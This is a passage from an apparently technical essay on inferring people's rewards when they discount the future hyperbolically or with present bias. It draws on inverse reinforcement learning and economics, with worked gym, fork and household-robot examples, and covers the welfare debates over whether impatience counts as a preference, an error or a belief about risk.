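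The two kinds of shaping can change the reward differently even when Φ is the same. Let Φ be 30 in the state the agent reaches by exercising, and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | True reward | After naive shaping | After sophisticated shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best plan for γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy, then go home | Go home |

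The second column of rewards gives the same naive behaviour as the first. Buying is again worth 1 at the start, and exercising is again worth −1 after it. But under the first column the naive agent buys because it plans to exercise, and under the second it buys because it enjoys buying. The third column keeps the reward for buying unchanged, because the sophisticated agent never expected to exercise. An observer of either agent can't tell whether exercise has any benefits.

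Neither kind of shaping has a simple formula like γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that works in every environment. In the table, naive shaping raises the reward for buying by 2 because the plan to exercise was worth 2 at that point but no longer appeals to the agent. Different transitions would require a different correction. Skalse and Abate construct the shaped reward backwards from the last states.

The bottom row of the table is an instance of their main negative result. Take any world that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, and in which the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching some non-final state. Let d₁ be the agent's discount function and d₂ the one that someone wants to use with the inferred reward. Unless

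d₁(1)/d₁(0) = d₂(1)/d₂(0),

every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. If d₂ is exponential, the counterpart can even have a different optimal policy. The result extends the earlier one about a wrong γ and has a similar proof.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if d₁ and d₂ differ at even one delay that can occur with the given number of states, the inference fails in some world, even if they match at the first step. The gym is such a world for the naive agent. A planner with γ = 0.5 discounts the first step by half, as the agent does. It goes home under the true reward but buys the membership under the shaped reward in the second column.

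As with a wrong γ, an observer who can rule out large rewards may be better off than these theorems suggest. The theorems apply to agents with noisy choices in worlds that end by a known time. Without that limit, a steady income would have infinite value to a hyperbolic discounter, as would all three options at the fork, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Schultheis and colleagues show that weights of 1/(1 + t/c)ᵐ avoid this problem if rewards are bounded and m is above 1. Skalse and Abate's results don't cover average-reward agents, and their exact description of the ambiguity doesn't cover resolute agents. A resolute agent's values depend on the time, and a reward that doesn't depend on the time can't always be adjusted to match them.

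Skalse and Abate prove that, when a task is certain to end, a hyperbolic discounter who compares two policies far enough in advance prefers the one with the higher undiscounted total, as a Blackwell-optimal agent does. In the gym example, one period in advance is enough, because exercise and its benefits are then worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2.

### Inferring tastes from broken plans

An observer can learn more from a plan that the agent abandons than from one it carries out. Suppose she knows the agent is a strict naive optimiser and knows everything about the gym except the cost of exercise. When the agent buys a membership, she learns that the cost is below 18, since otherwise the plan would not have been worth starting. When it goes home without exercising, she learns that the cost is above 15. If an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 bought the membership and exercised, she would learn only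 that the cost was below about 26.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. Their agents walk around a small grid with two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting at close range even if the cafe is better overall. The agent values an action a at delay t as

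EU(s, a, t) = U(s, a)/(1 + kt) + E[ EU(s′, a′, t + 1) ],

where U is the reward and a′ is the next action it expects to take. A naive agent predicts a′ as if it will still see the choice from a distance, at delay t + 1. A sophisticated agent predicts it at delay 0, which is how it will really choose.

The algorithm starts with equal probabilities over a range of rewards, beliefs, values of k, noise levels and agent types, then uses Bayes' rule to update them on the observed path. Evans and colleagues get definite answers despite the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe because the rewards depend only on where the agent eats, and the starting probabilities resolve the remaining ambiguity.

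In the first scenario, an agent takes the shortest path to the cafe but turns into a donut store on the way, although it could have gone to a nearer branch. If the agent knows about both branches, the algorithm infers that it is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, the cafe must be better than the donut store, but not so much better that the agent would have resisted the donuts. In the second scenario, an agent reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut store. A sophisticated agent would do this to escape temptation, but an agent might also take this route because it was heading for the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

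Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it choose the cafe before. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the most plausible explanation. In the second, people lacked this background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for one scenario and 40 for the other. False beliefs and simple preferences scored higher than time inconsistency in people's explanations and in the algorithm's. A single detour is weak evidence of temptation unless the observer already knows something about the agent's tastes and knowledge.

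In the third experiment, an agent ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, taking the longer route to the cafe. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 27 of 50 people (54%) agreed. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but a sample of 50 could easily give that result if people were evenly split. The result does show that many people don't simply count visits, as a model without time inconsistency in effect does when it infers a preference for donuts. It can't show that the cafe was the right answer, because the experiment compared the algorithm with people's guesses and not with the tastes of a real agent.

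### When a bias helps the observer

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people so that they could check each inferred reward against the true one. They gave them one bias at a time, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an illusion of control. The main test used 20 random worlds, each with ten states and 64 possible rewards. The observer knew the bias exactly and used Bayes' rule to infer the reward.

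With enough data, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which an observer inferred the reward better than from a perfectly rational person. This is because rational people with different rewards often do the same thing. In one grid, a rational agent always walks round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards. An agent that looks only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything at all, so its path shows whether the smaller reward has any value.

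A driving simulation gave the same result. The observer had four candidate rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it cared strongly about speed. The observer then learned about as much as it would from narrowing the four candidates to two.

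When the observer treated a biased person as a noisy optimiser, her conclusions could be so poor that she would have done better to ignore the data and keep her initial probabilities. She needed to account for the bias, but she didn't need to know its exact strength. In many cases, she still did better than under noisy rationality when she assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low discount factor instead of a limit on the number of steps.

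The study's hyperbolic discounters are less informative about people like the gym-goer. Chan and colleagues use a formula that divides the value of what follows by an amount that grows with that value. A single reward of size A at delay t is then worth A/(1 + ktA), which equals 1/(1/A + kt). If two rewards both move further away by the same number of steps, their denominators grow by the same amount, so their order never changes and the agent doesn't reverse its preference between $100 and $110. The agent also discounts large rewards more steeply than small ones, whereas people do the opposite. The finding that this agent can be informative therefore doesn't carry over to an agent that breaks its plans.

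### Estimating the discount function itself

Schultheis and colleagues take the reward as given and infer the discount function. Their method uses the moments when a person switches from one action to another, because both actions must then be worth the same to her. For any candidate pair of c and m, it computes the gap between the two actions' values at the observed switches. Pairs with a small gap fit the behaviour well.

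They tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, a person decides whether to spend her income or invest it, and in the other she moves along a line towards a small reward nearby or a large one further away. They added random errors to the switching times and computed the gap for a grid of candidate values. The gap was small near the true values in both tasks, and its slope mostly pointed towards them. The method has not yet been tested on real people.

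Schultheis and colleagues simulate an investor who spends at first and invests later, which they call a preference reversal. Her discount weights are measured from a fixed date, so she grows more patient over time, as she planned. In Skalse and Abate's terms, she is resolute. The naive gym-goer changes in the opposite direction, planning to be patient but then acting impatiently. Using a method built for resolute people would lead us to misinterpret the gym-goer's behaviour.

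Economists more often estimate present bias, in which a reward has a weight of 1 now and bγᵗ if it comes t periods later. Even an observer who knows the payments can't work out both b and γ from a single choice. At the fork with λ = 1, the log-odds of spending over taking the bonus are 2 − bγ/(1 − γ). Three people with different values of b and γ could all have log-odds of 1, and so choose spending 73% of the time that they take one of these two options. Their log-odds would differ if each had to make a binding choice one period ahead, when the log-odds are bγ × (2 − γ/(1 − γ)).

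| b | γ | Chooses spending now | Chooses spending one period ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no present bias) | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 73% | 50% |
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 73% | 33% |

Data from everyday life rarely include binding choices made in advance. Economists therefore look for circumstances that change a person's prospects but not her immediate reward, as with the factory owner's machines. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang (2015) used this approach to study women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, which has immediate drawbacks and a delayed benefit. They allowed for naivety, meaning that a woman may misjudge her own future present bias, which adds a third unknown to b and γ. They found evidence of both present bias and naivety.

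Fang and Wang also argued that data of this kind "generically" identify all three unknowns, meaning in all but exceptional cases. Abbring and Daljord replied in a published comment that the proof was faulty. They also showed that the definition of "generic" was too weak to be useful, because a model can meet it even if the data never identify the unknowns. Their criticism removes the general argument for believing that the mammogram estimates come from the women's choices and not from the formulas Fang and Wang assumed for the rewards, though it doesn't show that the estimates are wrong.

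## Should time preference be modelled apart from the reward?

Suppose Fang and Wang are right that present bias leads some women to put off a mammogram. A doctor who wants what is best for such a patient must still decide whether the patient's impatience is part of what she wants or an obstacle to it. An observer fitting the behaviour must decide whether to give the discount its own parameter, and this is easy to confuse with the question of whether a helper should drop that parameter when acting on the person's behalf.

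The question about fitting has a practical answer. If the observer's model has no parameter for the discount, the inferred reward absorbs its effect. At the fork, the observer who assumed γ = 0 counted the later income as part of the immediate rewards, and then mispredicted the agent once that income disappeared. The question about helping is ethical, and a better fit can't settle it. An economist may estimate γ carefully and still use the same γ when advising the person.

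A helper who wants to drop the discount can't simply delete γ and keep the reward. Suppose a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5 has log-odds of 1 for spending over the bonus. If u is the extra up-front pay from spending and d is the extra later income, an observer can infer only that u + d = 1 from the agent's choices. If she knows that u is 2, then d is −1, and a helper who weights all periods equally recommends the bonus. If she instead anchors u at 0 for convenience, then d is 1, and the same helper recommends spending. The agent would favour spending under either reward at γ = 0.5, so the choice of anchor matters only once someone changes the discount. To detach a reward from its discount, the observer needs further data or an anchor she can defend.

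### Four explanations of the same choice

A man at the fork spends 67% of the time, takes the bonus 24% of the time and saves without it 9% of the time. With λ = 1, each of these explanations fits his behaviour exactly:

- He is impatient. His discount factor is 0.5, with u = 2 and d = −1.
- He has a present bias. The payments are worth the same to him, but he weights a reward t periods away by bγᵗ, with b = 1/9 and γ = 0.9.
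- He expects the payments to stop. His own discount factor is 0.9, but he thinks that they have only a 5/9 chance of continuing each period, and 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.
- He prefers the smaller income, perhaps because the larger one comes with a job he dislikes. His discount factor is 0.9, with u = 0.1 and d = 0.1.

The impatient man may need no help. The man with a present bias might welcome a way to commit himself. The third man needs a guarantee or, if his fears are groundless, better information. Steering the fourth man towards saving would make him worse off.

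An experimenter could tell the explanations apart by changing the offer. The table shows how often the man would spend, counting only the times he chooses spending or the bonus.

| Explanation | Original offer | Binding choice one period ahead | Later payments guaranteed | Equal up-front pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 73% | 62% | 73% | 27% |
| Present bias | 73% | 33% | 73% | 27% |
| Expects payments to stop | 73% | 62% | 0.1% | 27% |
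| Prefers the smaller income | 73% | 71% | 73% | 71% |

Each change tests for one explanation, and if none has its distinctive effect, impatience is the remaining explanation. The middle test works only if the man believes the guarantee, and someone who expects promises to fail may well doubt it.

### Impatience as part of what the person wants

Economists have traditionally judged people's welfare by their choices, and Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this practice in 2008 against colleagues who wanted to correct people's mistakes. On this view, an outsider has no more authority over when someone should enjoy his money than over what he should spend it on. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended personal impatience on different grounds in 1984. Memories, plans and character traits connect a person to his later selves, and these connections weaken over time. Parfit thought it need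 not be irrational for someone to care less about a later self to whom he is less closely connected.

This position requires the least from the data. The helper uses the reward with the same discount factor the observer used to infer it, so shaping terms cancel and every reward in the family ranks the available plans in the same order. But in the world where the observer watched the person, his behaviour already maximises the inferred reward plus the bonus for randomness, so the helper can do little more than prevent his slips. To advise him about a changed world, she still needs an anchor.

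Respecting a person's impatience becomes ambiguous if the person doesn't discount exponentially. The naive gym-goer wants to exercise when he buys the membership and wants to go home once he has it. A helper who respects his impatience has to choose between his impatience when he bought the membership and his impatience now.

### Impatience as an error

In 1999 Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed judging a present-biased person's welfare from a long-run point of view. In the notation used here, their criterion sets b to 1 and keeps γ. The argument for this criterion is that a person gives a moment extra weight only while it is the present, and not when he looks at his life from any other moment.

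Each of the three people in the previous section's table of present bias chose spending 73% of the time. Under the long-run criterion, spending is better than the bonus by 2 − γ/(1 − γ).

| b | γ | Advantage of spending under the long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 0.9 | −7 |

A helper should therefore leave the first person alone, has no reason to intervene with the second, and should steer the third firmly towards the bonus. But she can't tell from their ordinary choices which of them she is helping. The criterion also treats two sorts of impatience differently. It has her override the third person's choice, although his γ is 0.9, but accept the first person's discount rate of 100% per period.

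Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) doubted that an economist could show which of a person's conflicting choices expresses his true interests. They proposed instead a criterion that ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances of the choice. For example, a strict optimiser with b = 1/9 and γ = 0.9 takes the bonus if he must commit a period ahead, but spends if he chooses on the day. Because his choices conflict, the criterion doesn't rank the two options.

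This approach works directly from choices, so it needs no inferred reward and avoids the problem of shaping. However, an economist using it can give no advice in just those cases where people seem to need it. Bernheim and Rangel let her discard choices that rest on a plain misunderstanding, such as those of American tourists in London who step into the road after checking for traffic on the wrong side. But if she also discarded choices made in the heat of the moment, she would be making a judgement about impatience, and would end up with something like the long-run criterion.

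### Discounting as a belief about risk

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them first, so the bird should give less weight to fruit that will take longer to ripen. If the crows arrive at a constant known rate h, the fruit survives until time t with probability exp(−ht). Weighting the fruit by this probability is exponential discounting with γ = exp(−h), although the bird need not be impatient.

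Peter Sozou suggested in 1998 that decision-makers don't know h, the rate at which a reward may disappear, and that this can make their discounting hyperbolic, as in the earlier example. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) extends this from single rewards to whole Markov decision processes. It shows that each policy has the same value under a discount function as under the matching distribution of risks. Someone observing one person in one environment therefore can't tell whether that person is impatient or cautious.

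*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates Sozou's account into two assumptions. The first is that people's estimates of the chance of receiving a delayed reward fall hyperbolically with the delay. The second is that they value the reward at its size times that chance, with no further reduction for a dislike of waiting. An experimenter can investigate the first by asking people how likely they think a delayed payment is to arrive. If people's estimates fall more slowly than the value they put on the payment, some of their discounting must have another source.

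Dasgupta and Maskin raise a more serious objection. They borrow a story from O'Donoghue and Rabin, in which most people in February would rather do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April than an eight-hour one on 15 April, but change their minds as 1 April approaches. Under Sozou's account, they should instead become more determined to do the shorter task, because as April gets closer and nothing has removed the task, they should lower their estimate of the chance that something will. Sozou's model explains why people seem more patient when an experimenter asks them about distant dates, but not why they abandon their plans.

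Dasgupta and Maskin explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose raspberries worth 1 are due on day 5, and blackberries worth 1.45 are due on day 20. The bird can guard only one bush. Crows come at a constant rate of 5% a day, and for each day before its due date, either fruit has a 4% chance of ripening on that day. Their formula gives these expected values:

| | Raspberries | Blackberries |
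|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| On day 5, if neither has ripened early | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The bird should start at the blackberry bush and move to the raspberries before day 5. The blackberries were attractive partly because they offered the chance of an early meal, and that chance shrinks as the days pass without one. The bird gains from switching, even though the switch looks like a loss of patience, and a helper who kept it at the blackberry bush would harm it. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges suited to typical situations of this kind. The same urges can mislead them when the date of a reward is certain, as with savings set aside for Christmas. So whether a reversal is an error depends on the situation as well as the person.

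If discounting reflects risk, it belongs in the transition function, and the observer must decide whether to use the person's beliefs or the true probabilities there. In a world of ten places with four moves each, a person's beliefs about where each move leads consist of 360 independent numbers. The observer would have to infer these, along with 40 rewards and a discount factor, from the 30 independent numbers in the person's policy. Rawat and Rust describe the usual solution, rational expectations, which assumes that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so the observer can estimate the risk from records of what happened. But if the man at the fork wrongly expects the payments to stop, the observer will underestimate his discount factor and take him for impatient.

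When the observer knows the reward, she can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025). With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers used servers' choices to infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. They assumed that winning the game was worth 1 to the server and losing it 0, but few decisions outside sport have such an obvious reward.

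Treating the discount as a risk that the process will end doesn't make the inferred reward any safer to use elsewhere. If the process continues after each step with probability p, and nothing has value once it ends, the average shaping term for an action is pE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where the expectation is conditional on continuing. This is the same term as for a discount factor of p. A helper who raises p to p′ by making the payments more secure therefore faces the same leftover term as one who raises the discount factor from p to p′.

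On the risk account, the helper should keep the discount if the risk is real, because it threatens her plans as much as the person's own. If he overestimates the risk, she should plan with the true probability and tell him why.

### The case against pure time preference

Some philosophers and economists object to any discounting that remains after accounting for risk. Henry Sidgwick held in 1874 that the mere difference between now and later is no reason to care more about one than the other. In 1928 Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit tolerated personal impatience but rejected it as a basis for public policy. He thought a harm to someone matters no less for happening in the next century, just as it matters no less for happening far away.

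None of this rules out discounting for risk. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive, which amounts to about a 10% chance of extinction within a century.

Defenders of time preference reply that strict neutrality is too demanding. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that it could require people alive today to save an unreasonably large share of their income, because any investment that pays off for ever outweighs a present sacrifice. He thought people could justifiably give more weight to themselves and those close to them. Neutrality also has a technical problem, which Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed in the 1960s. Under some natural conditions, no ranking of infinite streams can both treat all generations equally and always favour a stream that is better for some generation and worse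 for none.

The fork shows how extreme neutrality about time can become when the horizon is infinite. Suppose that spending gives 2 more units of reward immediately, while saving adds 0.01 to every later period. An average-reward helper and a Blackwell-optimal one both recommend saving, because under either criterion a permanent gain outweighs any one-off gain. But over a lifetime of 50 periods, saving adds only 0.5 in total, so a helper who sums the rewards of a finite life without discounting recommends spending. If the length of the life is uncertain, she has to weight each period by the chance that the person lives to see it. These weights form a discount function, but they come from mortality tables instead of the person's choices.

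This position requires the most of the inferred reward, because the helper always uses a different discount factor from the person's. If the person is impatient, the two factors are far apart and the leftover term is large. The helper can still give sound advice if the anchor is a known payment, or if she can bound the rewards tightly enough. Otherwise, she may believe she is correcting the person's impatience when she is only acting on the observer's choice of potential.

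### Can behaviour separate a preference from a bias?

Most of these positions assume that an observer can separate what a person wants from how well he pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour is enough to separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into a policy, mistakes included. An observer sees only the policy, and every reward function produces that policy under some planner.

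Suppose a man at the fork always spends. Each row of the table explains this perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spends, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing matters |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for spending, 0 otherwise | Let him spend |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for spending, 0 otherwise | Stop him from spending |

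Watching the man in other environments needn't help, because the observer can extend all three explanations to cover whatever he does there. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result of Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how badly the helper could then do. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy, and whatever the helper does, hers is at least half of the largest possible under some reward consistent with the man's behaviour.

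When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. With a few more lines to run the planner on the reward, any such program can also produce the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The three explanations in the table add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest.

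They also argue that a reasonable account of a person is much longer, because it has to specify each of his biases. Their example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture, but their result about signs doesn't depend on it. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few lines. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether a person is pursuing his goals or systematically defeating them.

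One reply is that modest assumptions are enough. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few "normative assumptions" about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from data. They point out that people often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make, so people must already share such assumptions. Assuming that people choose an action more often when it serves them better is enough to rule out the planner that defeats its own goals. Both noisy models in inverse reinforcement learning make this assumption.

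That assumption does not settle whether impatience is a bias or a preference. Suppose binding choices show that a man has b = 1/9 and γ = 0.9. One observer puts b in the planner and calls it a bias. Another treats the extra weight on the present as part of what he wants at each moment. The two observers predict the same choices in every experiment because they disagree only about what would be good for him. O'Donoghue and Rabin's criterion is one way to supply the further assumption needed to choose between them.

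A helper could ask the man which of his choices he stands by. If he asked her to help him commit to one of them, that would be good evidence that he stands by it, although Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If she respects his answer, she is also making a normative assumption, but many people would accept it more readily than an economist's verdict.

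### Combining people with different discount rates

A helper may serve several people who are not equally patient. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that works for a couple, Alice and Bob. To illustrate the difficulty of combining different time preferences, the paper uses a single person with two competing aims. Each day, the person either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Each plan's total value is the sum of its values for the two aims.

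| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. If the person adds up the values again tomorrow, he reaches the same conclusion, so he plays every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Each aim discounts exponentially and is consistent by itself. An observer who explained the behaviour with a single reward would conclude, whatever the discount factor, that play is more rewarding than work. A helper using that reward would tell the person to keep playing.

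Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the combined preferences to obey the standard axioms of expected utility, to be consistent over time, and to rank two plans equally whenever every individual does. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. Seen from today, tomorrow's values have weights w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂. A decision made tomorrow with the original weights agrees with today's plan only if w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂ have the same ratio as w₁ and w₂. When both weights are nonzero, this requires γ₁ = γ₂. Therefore, no single reward function on the original states, with any discount factor, can represent a group whose members differ in patience.

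Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv reached a similar conclusion in economics. They proved in 2014 that a planner who adds up the utilities of people with different discount factors must be present-biased, even if none of those people is. With equal weights and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the planner values a reward one period away at 0.70 of an immediate one. This value is multiplied by 0.76 for the second period of delay, by 0.81 for the third, and eventually by close to 0.9 for each further period, as the impatient person's share of the total becomes negligible. In their laboratory experiment, about three quarters of the people who made choices on behalf of others showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Hyperbolic discounting in a household's decisions therefore does not show that anyone in the household discounts hyperbolically.

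Pitis's proposed solution is to let the weights depend on the past. At every step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor, so it needs to remember only one extra number per person. In the example, the weights after one day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again and then working is now worth 2.68, and working from now on is worth 2.70, so the person starts work as planned.

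This restores consistency but favours the more patient member of the couple. After ten days, play has about 0.3% of the weight of work, so a robot following the rule would soon serve that person almost exclusively. The rule would also bind people for ever to the preferences they had on the first day. Pitis therefore suggests letting the weights drift back towards people's current preferences. In a version of the example where the person gradually comes to value occasional play, one such compromise leads to one day of play, then 14 days of work, then one day of play in every ten. Judged by the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for playing once and then working for ever.

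Pitis leaves open whether there is an "objective" time preference that everyone ought to have. Sidgwick and Ramsey thought there was. If so, a helper could apply it to both Alice and Bob, and a single discounted reward would represent them both. But the helper would then be using each person's reward with a different discount factor from the one an observer used to infer it, and each reward would add its own leftover term to the sum. An anchor that the observer picked for Alice could change what the helper does for Bob.
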